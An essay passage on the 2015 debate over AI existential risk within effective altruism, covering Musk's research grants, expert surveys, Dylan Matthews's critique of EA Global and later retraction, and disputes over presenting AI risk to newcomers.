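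Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that one winner, MIRI's Benja Fallenstein, would study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Other teams would study how AI could learn what people want by watching them, how it could explain its decisions, how it would affect the economy, and how to keep people in control of weapons. Dietterich's project was about systems that notice when they can't cope with a new situation. Tegmark said that the *Terminator* films distracted people from the real issues.

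The grants gave academics a reason to work on safety and helped build the kind of field that Ord had recommended building early. But they don't show that the donors or recipients thought extinction was likely, since many of the projects would have been worth funding even if nobody had worried about it.

### What AI researchers thought

Musk's gift did not satisfy the sceptics. In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam said in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, published on Marginal Revolution, that as far as he knew, Hawking, Musk and Gates had done no substantial work on AI. He instead cited researchers such as Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Etzioni, who also signed the open letter, thought that people who feared AI were confusing intelligence with autonomy.

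Scott Alexander replied the same month with a list of eminent AI researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk or a coming leap in machine intelligence. Besides Alan Turing and Good, it included Stuart Russell, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on training AI by reward. The list disproved the claim that no real expert was concerned. But Alexander chose people because they had made such statements, so the list doesn't show what share of the field agreed. Some people on it didn't want to prevent the outcome. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected machines to replace humans and welcomed them as our heirs.

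Alexander thought the sceptics and believers among AI researchers wanted nearly the same thing, which was for a few bright people to start on the problem while everyone else avoided panicking or banning AI research. Even LeCun wanted people to design precautions. Alexander believed the real disagreement was over how soon to prepare, and he suspected that many researchers had not considered that takeoff might be very fast.

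Surveys can measure disagreement better than lists of endorsers, as long as the people who disagree answer them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013. A short version of the results was published in 2014. Etzioni ran a poll in 2016, and the forecasting project AI Impacts has run a series of larger ones.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Did it ask about harm to humanity? |
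|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Yes |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 | 41% | No |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | about 15% | Yes |

Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, 65% of the people who had attended conferences on AGI replied, compared with 29% of the 100 most-cited AI researchers and 10% of a Greek AI association. Over 40% of all the answers came from the conference group, whose members probably expect such a machine sooner than most of their colleagues do.

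In their invitation, Müller and Bostrom asked people to reply especially if they thought the exercise was "futile or misguided". They also said the results would go into Bostrom's book, which may have discouraged some of them from replying.

### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent a question from Etzioni to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for long and important contributions to the field. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, of the 80 who answered, nobody chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years and 20 (25%) chose never.

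Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity, though his survey had not asked about a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016) replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had counted Russell, who had answered "more than 25 years", on his side. They wrote that by the same reasoning people should ignore catastrophic climate change, and that Etzioni could just as well have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

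Dafoe and Russell were right that the two surveys didn't conflict. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent's date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was also more than 25 years away, and superintelligence would presumably take longer. Bostrom suspected that the experts were giving too little weight to later dates. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of safety research likewise said they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted to start the research then because they thought it would take several decades.

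Dafoe and Russell's own figure should be treated with some caution, though. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited researchers who answered Bostrom saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 of the 100 researchers in that group replied, so "more than half" may mean 15 people. If it does, the true share of the 100 could be anything from 15% to 86%, depending on what the other 71 thought. The category also included outcomes that were bad "on balance" but far short of extinction.

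Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but still thought his poll had contributed useful data.

AI Impacts has tried to avoid some of these problems. According to its *FAQ*, it writes to every author it can reach from a set of leading conferences and journals, does not reveal the topic in its invitation, and pays participants. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 85% of those invited did not answer, but these results still make it hard to claim that AI researchers dismiss the danger.

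### What endorsements could tell a donor

By the end of 2015, Russell's support alone had made it difficult to claim fairly that only cranks worried about AI. A donor who had ignored the subject because of that belief now had to look at the arguments.

It is harder to say how much the endorsements should raise one's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. If a famous scientist is twice as likely to give a warning when the danger is serious as when it isn't, one warning doubles the odds that it is serious, and ten independent warnings multiply them by about 1,000. But ten people persuaded by the same book are hardly better evidence than one. Musk had read Bostrom, Gates agreed with Musk, and Musk said he gave his money because of the open letter, which came out of a conference he had attended. Tegmark and Russell helped write both the op-ed and the letter's research priorities. Much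 of the apparent agreement therefore came from a small number of people.

What each person knew also matters. Hawking could say with authority that physics allows machines to be more intelligent than people, though few critics denied it. Musk had invested in Vicarious to follow developments in AI, so he had probably seen more of the industry than Hawking. Neither had any special knowledge of how hard AGI would be to build or control. AI researchers knew far more about existing systems, but they had a poor record of predicting when human-level AI would arrive. Some of the letter's signatories also stood to gain from more research funding. Russell, Dietterich and others later won grants, although Musk announced his gift only after the letter came out.

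Donors choosing between bednets and AI safety research needed to know how much the research would reduce the danger, so even a reliable estimate of the danger would not have been enough. The open letter supported the view that useful research was possible, but its signatories did not estimate how much an extra million dollars would reduce the risk.

Musk's gift further complicated the question of whether the cause needed more money, which donors could not settle by counting famous supporters. A donor who agreed with LeCun that a few people should work on precautions might have supported the cause in 2012 but decided in July 2015 that 37 teams were enough. Another donor might have noticed that applicants had asked for about 14 times as much money as they received, and concluded that more funding would be useful.

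Gates had more money to give than almost anyone and knew a great deal about both computing and global health. After saying he was concerned about superintelligence, he continued to put most of his philanthropy into health and poverty. His foundation had spent years building expertise in those fields, so his choice is weak evidence about what a new donor should do. But it shows that someone could share Musk's worry without making AI risk their main cause.

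## Press and academic critics after EA Global 2015

Gates worried about superintelligence but still spent most of his money on health. In August 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews began to fear that effective altruists would not keep that balance. He had written about members who took well-paid jobs to give to global health charities, and he associated the movement with buying bednets and campaigning to get hens out of cages. Then he went to its conference, EA Global, and described it in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015).

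### The conference at Google

The conference ran from 31 July to 2 August on Google's campus in Mountain View, California. On its main panel, Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and MIRI's Nate Soares discussed AI taking over. Most of Matthews's conversations with other attendees were about AI too. The organisers let journalists quote what they heard. Matthews later wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that they changed this rule for every later EA Global because of him.

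The programme also covered other subjects. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, by Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism, pointed out that Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money to education, development and renewable energy, had given a featured talk just before the panel. Other speakers discussed animal welfare.

### Whether AI had displaced global poverty

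Matthews wrote that the movement had begun mostly as a fight against global poverty and was turning into a way to fund computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

He was right about how the movement began. His evidence for the change was one weekend in Silicon Valley, where AI was bound to be popular. Hutchinson and her colleague replied that people focused on AI were a minority, and that GiveWell, Giving What We Can, The Life You Can Save and Charity Science still concentrated on poor countries. In the 2014 survey, too, more members supported fighting poverty than supported work on AI or the far future.

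But a minority can have most of the prestige. One effective altruist, commenting on a reply to Matthews, wrote that poverty "genuinely is increasingly marginalised and dismissed as an EA cause", and quoted another member's remark that people committed to it were often treated as "incomplete or fledgling EAs". The commenter also suspected some groups of talking about poverty mainly to attract newcomers. The commenter preferred measurable causes and had missed the conference because of a visa problem, so was not a neutral witness. Still, the complaint was about respect, which a count of organisations doesn't measure.

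Hutchinson and her colleague did not defend the "rounding error" remark. They called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of people in poverty, and added that reducing poverty also helps the long-run future, because healthier people get more education, produce more and fight less. Their reply doesn't compare the benefits of reducing poverty with those of preventing extinction, so someone who believes the remark can agree with all of it and still think preventing extinction would do vastly more good.

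Other outlets strengthened the charge as they repeated it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems* (2015) summarized Matthews's worry that white, male technology workers were skewing the movement's priorities. Boing Boing (2015) said the movement had decided that the coming AI uprising was far more important than any other humanitarian effort, although Matthews had attributed that opinion only to people he met. It acknowledged that effective altruists still seemed to be doing plenty of good work on other problems.

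### The wizard who wants ten dollars

Matthews then explained the reasoning behind the remark. About 108 billion people have lived so far. If humanity lasts another 50 million years at current rates, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, so everyone born up to 2015 would make up only 0.0036% of all humans who ever live. Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 future lives makes that share smaller still.

Matthews paraphrased Bostrom as concluding that a minute reduction in extinction risk saves 100 billion more lives than preventing the genocide of a billion people. Bostrom's own figure was 10^20 lives, about a billion times as many.

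The attendees' argument was that even a tiny chance of reducing AI risk beats fighting poverty, because so many future lives depend on it. Matthews objected that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything", as Ball (2021), in *My expected value is bigger than yours*, quotes him. Suppose a wizard tells you that humans will go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell, and you think there is a 10^-17 per cent chance that he is right. That is a probability of 10^-19, and 10^-19 × 10^52 = 10^33 expected lives, so you should pay him. (Matthews gave the answer as 10^32, but a factor of ten hardly matters here.)

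In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Ryan Carey complained that Matthews had attacked an argument MIRI had disowned years earlier. Matthews had also credited Pascal's mugging to Bostrom instead of Yudkowsky. Carey thought Matthews should have raised his objections with MIRI's staff, who were at the conference and easy to approach. MIRI complained that the Vox article contained a "surprisingly common misconception" that the case for AI safety depends on a very small chance of disaster.

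Matthews, however, attributed this reasoning to attendees, not to MIRI. Another attendee confirmed under Carey's post that people had "definitely used this reasoning", and Karnofsky had often heard it from MIRI's supporters. So the argument was common, and Matthews had a good objection to it. The objection does not refute MIRI's own case, because MIRI thought the chance was not small.

### Counting the zeroes

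Matthews also argued that the probabilities were made up. In his example, giving $1,000 to MIRI might lower the chance that AI kills everyone by 10^-17, which would save 10^35 lives in expectation and make it a brilliant donation. Or it might lower the chance by a far smaller number, which he wrote out as a decimal and Scott Alexander counted as 10^-66, and save practically nobody. Matthews did not believe anyone understood the risks well enough to know which number was right.

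Alexander replied on 12 August in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes*. He said we do know that the second number is wrong, because "nothing is ever 10^-66". To show how small it is, he imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI when the following things happen:

| Event | Alexander's probability |
|---|---|
| A tornado sucks the researcher into the air | 10^-12 |
| A meteorite hits him | 10^-16 |
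| Terrorists blow up the building he lands on | 10^-15 |
| The 2016 election is between Trump and Sanders | 10^-4 |
| That election ends in a tie | 10^-2 |
| He has won the lottery twice in a row | 10^-16 |

The first three probabilities are for any given second. Multiplying all six gives 10^-65, so anyone who puts the chance that a $1,000 donation helps MIRI prevent a catastrophe at 10^-66 thinks this whole story is ten times as likely.

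Even Alexander's figures were questionable. Trump won the Republican nomination the next year and Sanders came second for the Democratic one, so one chance in 10,000 was probably much too low for that contest. But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the figures being accurate to within a factor of a thousand.

Matthews's smaller number was also far lower than he needed. MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, published that summer, put the cost of saving a life with bednets at $3,400, so $1,000 saves about 0.3 lives. The research donation does equal good if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.3 divided by the number of lives at stake:

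| Lives at stake | Reduction in risk that matches $1,000 of bednets |
|---|---|
| 10^52 | 3 × 10^-53 |
| 10^50 (Bostrom's estimate with a 1% chance of being right) | 3 × 10^-51 |
| 10^16 (Bostrom's cautious estimate) | 3 × 10^-17 |
| 7 billion (people alive in 2015) | 4 × 10^-11 |

A sceptic who accepts Bostrom's estimate, discounted to 10^50, therefore only has to believe that the reduction is below about 10^-51. Alexander's method works against this claim too. Without the election and one of the lottery wins, the probabilities of the tornado, the meteorite, the bomb and the other lottery win still multiply to 10^-51. Hardly anyone thinks a donation to AI safety is less likely to help than those four events are to happen together.

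Alexander's reply rebuts Matthews's numbers, but it makes it harder to justify refusing the wizard. If sensible people never assign probabilities as low as 10^-51, they can't assign one to the wizard's claim either, and they have to pay him. Matthews's main point was that an argument that works at any believable probability can't be used to tell a good project from a swindle. Alexander didn't dispute this and agreed that the reasoning was on very shaky philosophical ground, but he said the AI risk movement didn't depend on it or use it very often.

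A donation's effect on the risk of catastrophe is the chance that it prevents one minus the chance that it causes one. Alexander showed that the first chance can't be absurdly small, but the effect could still be tiny if the two chances are almost equal, or harmful if the second is larger. Matthews had raised this possibility, saying it was hard to think of ways to tackle the problem except by doing more AI research, which might bring the apocalypse closer. Carey answered that people could also talk to politicians, forecast the technology, and work on safety methods while slowing work that only made AI more powerful. He thought it would be odd if every one of these increased the danger. This is a reasonable defence of the cause, but a donor to a particular group still has to know whether that group helps.

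Alexander also defended made-up numbers in general, using an example from 80,000 Hours. A typical doctor in a rich country adds about four years of healthy life to patients each year. If the doctor earns $150,000 and gives a tenth of it to an effective charity, the donation adds about 300 years of healthy life. The estimate for doctors could be 50 times too low without changing the conclusion that giving does more good than practising medicine.

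Whether AI risk passes the same test depends on which lives a donor counts. If only people alive in 2015 count, the comparison with bednets could favor either one, because nobody knew how much the research would reduce the risk. Counting 10^16 future lives leaves a much larger margin for error.

Carey suggested a more modest way to count future people. He wrote that if each of the next dozen generations mattered even 10% as much as we do, together they would matter more than everyone alive. With eight billion people in each generation, they would count as much as 9.6 billion present people (12 × 0.1 × 8 billion). This is a good answer to anyone who gives the future no weight, but it roughly doubles the stakes, so it moves the break-even point by only about a factor of two.

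### What was left of the doubt

Matthews was also unsure whether AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people, whether AI would be an agent rather than a tool, and what "friendly" would mean for a machine. Carey thought none of these doubts made the odds anywhere near as low as 10^-50. Someone who is unsure about a claim should put its probability closer to 50%, and four claims at 50% each still have a 6% chance of all being true.

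One commenter replied that a $1,000 donation couldn't be judged this way, because it obviously didn't have a 50% or 25% chance of saving the world. Another asked for evidence that human-level AI would probably lead to superintelligence, that the result would probably be bad, and that people had a credible chance of changing it. Carey answered the first point confidently, saying that AI already beat people at chess and *Jeopardy!* and would have real power once it was better than any human at trading, persuasion or computer security.

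He found the last one "harder". He listed MIRI's theoretical results, millions of dollars in donations, dozens of supportive experts, Bostrom's book and meetings with the British and German governments, and admitted that none of this yet showed how to make AI safe. But he thought a young and growing group had a reasonable chance of finding out. A reader following the exchange said this was the reason they wouldn't put AI safety first. Once the tiny probabilities were set aside, Matthews's doubt became the same one Karnofsky and Wildeford had raised about whether anyone could tell that the work was helping.

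Alexander also replied to people who dismissed AI as too strange, arguing that the argument from future lives applies just as well to giant asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance that one will hit Earth, and it is far above 10^-66. Anyone who rejects the argument therefore needs a reason that also covers asteroids, and doubts about AI don't provide one.

### The charge of self-interest

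Matthews thought the attendees' background explained their conclusions. He described the movement as very white, very male and full of technology workers, and wrote that its ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests of the movement's members". In his view, the computer science graduates had persuaded one another that the best way to save the world was computer science research.

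Carey said nobody could escape this charge, because critics call people who worry about AI ignorant if they aren't computer scientists and self-serving if they are. He also thought the charge didn't fit the best-known of them. Yudkowsky had set out to build AI, then switched to making it safe. Bostrom was a philosopher who took up the subject because he thought it important. Russell was already an AI professor when he decided, during a sabbatical, that Yudkowsky's concerns had merit. A commenter added that some members had moved into computer science after they began to worry about AI, and that the same accusation could be made against people who campaigned for animals or the poor.

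These stories show that self-interest didn't lead those people to the cause, though it may have influenced the hundreds of programmers who heard the argument and liked it. But if self-interest explained most of the support, professional AI researchers should have been the keenest, since more of the money would go to people like them. Two such researchers, Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks, were among the best-known sceptics. The charge is therefore more useful as a warning to attendees, who heard mostly from people like themselves, than as an explanation of why people supported the cause.

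Matthews suspected a similar bias in meta-charity, which means giving to organisations that recruit donors or raise money for other charities. Ball, who also quoted this passage, agreed with him that "ultimately you have to stop being meta". Meta-charity makes sense in simple cases. If a dollar spent on fundraising brings in three dollars for bednets, it does more good than a dollar spent directly on nets. But if the money raised always goes into more fundraising, it never buys any nets. Supporters can always say the direct benefits will come later, while the money pays for jobs, travel and conferences in their own movement.

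Hutchinson and her colleague wrote that there was "some truth" to his description of the movement as self-congratulatory, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism had a full-time employee working on inclusivity.

Some critics wanted effective altruists to cut themselves off from the people who worried about AI. Jeff Kaufman, who himself gave to the global poor, argued against this in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015), and his argument did not depend on AI research being worth funding. Alexander warned that Matthews could be excluded next, because Matthews cared a great deal about farm animals and a critic could easily ask why anyone would worry about chickens while millions of families lived on the minimum wage. Alexander gave less than a third of his own donations to charities that worked on existential risk. He admitted that he couldn't justify the proportion and called it an exception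 he made to stay sane.

### Srinivasan on robots and power

*Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's review of *Doing Good Better*, appeared in the *London Review of Books* in September 2015. Despite its title, the review has only two paragraphs on existential risk, and its account of the conference comes from Matthews.

Srinivasan used AI to illustrate a weakness in MacAskill's method. She described his example of an Oxford student deciding whether to go into politics. About one in 30 politically ambitious students on the same course had become members of Parliament. MacAskill combined this with an estimate of the resources a member controls, and valued the attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan thought that as the figures in such calculations became less certain, the calculations became less useful and people became more likely to get the answers they wanted. She found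 it unsurprising that Silicon Valley had calculated that the world needed more money for computers.

This argument is better than the one about the wizard because it doesn't depend on the probability being tiny. MacAskill could at least use a record of past students. Nobody had a record of past attempts to prevent an AI catastrophe, so anyone making a calculation had more room to be swayed by their hopes. But fears and dislikes can bias a guess too, and Srinivasan did not examine whether AI was dangerous. She also wrote that the movement's favoured solution was to invest in "AI research", without distinguishing research that makes AI safe from research that makes it powerful.

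Most of Srinivasan's review is about poverty and political power rather than AI. She complained that MacAskill said almost nothing about why so many people are poor. He did not discuss debt, imperialism, war or the exploitation of workers, and the word "oppression" appeared once in his book. She thought effective altruists tried to understand power only in order to work with it. She granted that their principles did not rule out an anticapitalist revolution, if that would do the most good. But to recommend one, they would have to estimate the value and probability of a society nobody has seen, and she doubted that anyone could.

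A donor who agrees with her has no reason to move money from MIRI to bednets, because bednets don't change debt or exploitation. She still set up a regular donation, halfway through the book, to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households in Kenya and Uganda.

Srinivasan's concern with power could have led her to take AI more seriously. Carey had pointed out that a very powerful AI, even if it were a mere tool, would let one person dominate everyone else. Who owned such a machine would matter at least as much as international trade or debt, but neither Srinivasan nor MacAskill's book, as she describes it, discussed that possibility.

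She also objected to the impartiality behind the calculations. MacAskill had visited a hospital in Addis Ababa and hugged women with fistulas, which are injuries from childbirth. He later decided not to donate to the charity that funded the hospital, because he could help more people elsewhere and thought it arbitrary that he had met these women. Srinivasan answered that who our friends and family are is just as arbitrary, and we don't think our duties to them are weaker for it. If she is right, her argument counts heavily against giving to people who won't be born for centuries, whom no donor can meet. It also counts against a donor buying bednets if they have never been to Africa and their neighbours need a soup kitchen.

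Critics could make the political complaint without mentioning AI. In July 2015, before the conference, *Boston Review* published a forum on effective altruism, with a lead essay by Peter Singer and responses from other writers. Singer's critics were worried about aid to the global poor, the kind of giving that Matthews wanted to protect, and AI was not a significant part of the discussion.

Academics have continued to make much the same criticisms. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott observe that critics have widely attacked the movement's moral philosophy and its conservative political implications, but that few people have studied its philanthropic work. They compared its work on tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and AI safety, and found that its members relied on claims to technical and scientific expertise in all three. The movement's reliance on experts and measurement therefore did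 not originate with its work on AI.

### Matthews's retraction

Matthews kept writing about effective altruism for Vox. In 2022, he described it in *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* as "more powerful and more idiosyncratic" than the movement he had encountered in 2013. He later left journalism for Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. In April 2026, he published the essay in which he said he had been wrong about AI.

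His new employer gave him a reason to reach this conclusion, but he was specific about his mistakes. In 2015 he had trusted mainstream institutions to react if AI mattered. He later decided they were worse at prediction than he had assumed, or less interested in it. Most computer scientists hadn't expected deep learning to succeed so quickly, and businesses had been unprepared for COVID.

He also found that he had been prejudiced against "futurism". He saw himself as a grumpy empiricist and thought any argument requiring several leaps of imagination was slightly frivolous. He took self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but not machines that could outsmart people. He had thought reasoning about such machines from first principles was unreliable, but in this case it worked "shockingly well".

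He took back only part of his criticism. He did not say he should have agreed with everyone at the conference about the dangers of AI, since they disagreed with one another and still do. Two of the people he met there, the philosopher Amanda Askell and the programmer Buck Shlegeris, weren't yet working on AI safety full time. He admired their openness to the idea that AI might matter enormously. He also did not revisit the wizard argument, and rapid progress in AI doesn't make it any more sensible to multiply 10^52 by an invented probability.

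The biggest change was that Matthews now gives much more weight to people from this community, partly because of their recent forecasts. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who had been so sceptical of unproven causes in 2013, made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025, but underestimated how much the companies would earn. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and by Matthews's count the true figure was heading for $650 billion to $700 billion.

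These successes are good evidence of who can forecast AI progress, but much weaker evidence of who can make AI safe. A person can predict spending on data centres without knowing whether any research will prevent a catastrophe. Matthews mentioned the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, some of whose predictions had gone badly wrong.

The reader who couldn't name a breakthrough by MIRI also doubted that the movement had brought worries about AI into the mainstream. The reader argued that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already made people familiar with hostile machines, so governments and churches might have worried about recent AI without effective altruists. In the reader's view, the money might have done more good if the movement had kept to malaria nets and hen welfare. A supporter answered that nets are a poor investment if AI kills everyone within a few years.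 A net lasts only about three years, but most of its estimated benefit comes from small children growing up and living for decades.

Another reader thought that money from AI might eventually pay for bed nets. Anthropic's seven founders, several of whom had close ties to the movement, had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The reader estimated the pledge at roughly $37.8 billion, almost ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever granted, and expected a substantial part to go to causes other than AI. Whether that happens depends on what the company is worth when the founders sell their shares and on what they then choose to fund.

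The blogger henryaj argued in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that being right had made things worse. Matthews had praised people from the conference for "incredibly impactful work", but a large impact can be good or bad. Effective altruists helped invent training with human feedback and were among the first to work out scaling laws, which predict how much a language model improves as it gets larger. Henryaj thought nobody would have risked hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single model without those predictions. He cited the journalist Karen Hao's account of Dario Amodei's time at OpenAI. When Microsoft was about to supply a computer with 10,000 advanced chips, Amodei wanted to use all of them for the next language model, but many colleagues were sceptical or preferred to go more gradually.

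henryaj drew a comparison with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard kept the idea from other scientists and urged colleagues not to publish. He pressed the United States to build the weapon only when he believed Germany was working on one. In henryaj's view, people who saw the danger of AI early should also have begun with secrecy, because it isn't obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions on language models at the time. He conceded that the same things might have happened without them.

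A defender of the movement instead conceded that nobody could point to a catastrophe that AI safety researchers had prevented, because AI had not yet been capable of causing one.

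## The dispute over presenting AI risk to newcomers

Matthews went to the 2015 conference thinking of effective altruists as the people who bought bednets, which was how they usually described themselves to outsiders. Many members, including some who considered AI risk far more important, thought this was the right way to introduce the movement, but others found it misleading.

Anyone who gave a talk, wrote a website or ran a student group had to choose where to begin. They could start with global poverty and mention AI later, start with AI, or teach newcomers a method for comparing causes and let them apply it. A member who gave only to MIRI might still start with malaria, because more people would keep listening.

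### What newcomers read in 2015

William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* was one of two books that introduced the movement to a wide audience in 2015. It covered poverty charities, animal welfare, global catastrophic risks and other causes, according to a comment by Carl Shulman under Slate Star Codex's *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015). In *Moral Renegades* (2016), Simpson summarized the book's advice on bednets, guide dogs, medical careers, politics and sweatshops without mentioning AI. He worried that "Silicon Valley types" might take over the movement, but his example of what they would want was a cure for ageing.

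Peter Singer left AI risk to the last chapter of *The Most Good You Can Do*, where he explained Bostrom's argument about extinction and MIRI's case for making AI safe. He called such ideas the further reaches of philosophical conversation and added, "If these discussions lead in strange directions, never mind". Gleiberman (2023) quotes this line in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, a study of how effective altruists talked to different audiences.

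The organisations' websites differed in which causes they promoted. Shulman wrote that Giving What We Can still recommended only poverty charities in August 2015. It had opened its pledge to people who gave to other causes, but most of those who then joined were animal activists. Gleiberman notes that 80,000 Hours has put AI and other existential risks at the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems since 2016. Some people heard about AI first. One of Scott Alexander's readers had learned of effective altruism from the Singularity Institute's appeals for donations, years before hearing of Singer.

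Alexander counted about 30 events at the San Francisco conference that alarmed Matthews. One was explicitly about AI and two were about existential risk in general. The Melbourne conference had only one item on AI or existential risk, and one on Christianity. These counts show that the organisers had not built the programme around AI, but they understate how much attention AI got in San Francisco, where Elon Musk was on the AI panel.

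Introductions that emphasized poverty also described most members' giving fairly well. Of the 813 effective altruists in the movement's 2014 survey, 211 had donated to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI. Out of ten causes, AI risk came fifth, other existential risks seventh and the rest of the far future last. Alexander thought even these figures overstated interest in AI, because websites concerned with AI had done the most to publicise the survey.

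The people who wrote the introductions were less typical of the members. In 2012, as Gleiberman points out, MacAskill wrote approvingly that new effective altruists tended to start with global poverty or animal suffering and often came to accept the arguments for reducing existential risk later. An introduction based on what most members supported would therefore look quite different from one based on what some leaders believed.

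### The case for starting with poverty

The simplest reason to start with poverty was that newcomers could understand it at once and check the claims themselves. Yudkowsky argued in 2015 that only "sending money to Africa" was "immediately comprehensible as Good". He thought effective altruists needed a cause like that because some of their other ideas, such as choosing a cause by calculation, put people off. He therefore opposed making existential risk or animal welfare the movement's public face, and thought adding AI was "just shooting yourself in the foot".

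Poverty also gave people a strong reason to donate. One effective altruist pointed out in 2014 that Singer's drowning child makes the case for giving a lot much more vividly than any general remark about the long-term future. Jonas Vollmer, who helped run Raising for Effective Giving, said in 2018 that the group prioritized the long-term future, but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

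Others worried that AI would discredit the movement's other causes. In notes from a 2014 conversation, Peter Wildeford and Michael Bitton listed interests within the movement that might put people off, including AGI, insect suffering and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). They feared that someone who liked the work on poverty might leave after discovering these other interests. Alexander, who gave to AI charities, agreed on Slate Star Codex that existential risk "isn't the most useful public face" for the movement, but he still wanted the people who worked on it to be welcome.

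AI risk was hard to present to newcomers partly because advice to donate to it can sound more extreme than it is. Alexander estimated that donors gave about $50 billion a year to global poverty and less than $5 million to AI risk, so a person who says "give to AI" may only mean that AI should get more than one ten-thousandth of what poverty gets. A newcomer who doesn't know the figures may think the person means that poverty hardly matters, which some of the people Matthews met had said.

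*Where is effective altruism going?*, a post on the blog Earthbound Report, shows how talk of AI risk could look to a sympathetic outsider. The blogger found the movement exciting and did not think it had lost its way, but he thought preparing for AI made about as much sense as making contingency plans for zombies. He hoped the subject would not come to dominate the movement, "particularly in the media". He also complained that Bostrom's talk left out pandemics and climate change, which people could do something about. He might have accepted an introduction to existential risk that started with pandemics.

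One reader is weak evidence, and nobody in this dispute tested different introductions on similar audiences. People who had tried such introductions disagreed about them. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours thought bednets often struck people as a naive answer to the world's greatest problems. An effective altruist replied that he and a few others had recommended bednets without getting that reaction, and that many of his friends already thought they were a good idea.

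In *The hidden cost of shifting away from poverty*, Zach Groff argued that more of the effective altruists who cared about other causes should gain experience in poverty work. Researchers and charities in that field had more money, a longer history, and established ways to train people for research and policy. On this view, someone who started with poverty and later moved to AI would have learned something useful.

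### The charge of bait and switch

Several effective altruists thought their movement was running a bait and switch, attracting newcomers by talking about poverty and then trying to interest them in AI risk. David Pearce wrote in 2015 that many people concerned with existential risk seemed to view the rest of the movement merely as a way to recruit. In 2017, an anonymous member who had worked for one of the movement's organisations reported hearing people say, with a wink, that they talked about poverty to get people in the door.

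Gleiberman found evidence for the charge in old forum posts. In 2011 a high-school student asked why the group that became 80,000 Hours always talked about lives saved. A leader of Giving What We Can, writing as "Utilitymonster", answered that this was exactly right for the group's public face, and that it should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" and direct resources to it later if an excellent opportunity came up. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he valued the rest of effective altruism only for its visibility and for eventually getting people involved in "the actual plot".

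Gleiberman concludes that the movement had two messages from the beginning, one about poverty for the public and another about AI and similar subjects for its core members. In her account, vague phrases such as "doing good" helped recruits move from the first to the second. She read thousands of public posts and web pages over four years, so the quotations are hard to dismiss as one or two careless remarks. But they can't show how many members thought this way, and some come from people who were open about their views, as MacAskill was in 2012.

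Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, which draws on this research, goes further, claiming that effective altruism "has always been devoted to this agenda". The movement's funding contradicts that claim. Shulman noted in August 2015 that Open Philanthropy had recently given about $1 million to a grant programme on AI, and $25 million to GiveDirectly the previous week. Donations to the Against Malaria Foundation also paid for bednets, as the donors had intended.

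The switch affected people who gave more than money. Someone might join a student group to fight poverty, make friends there, and then find that the most respected members wanted them to work on AI. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, read introductions that were mostly about poverty, then attended a conference in Oxford where the leaders seemed to put the far future first. He was happy with this because he found their reasons sound. But the difference between the introductions and the leaders' priorities made him uneasy, and he compared it to "a conspiracy or a church", where people learn the real beliefs only as they become more involved.

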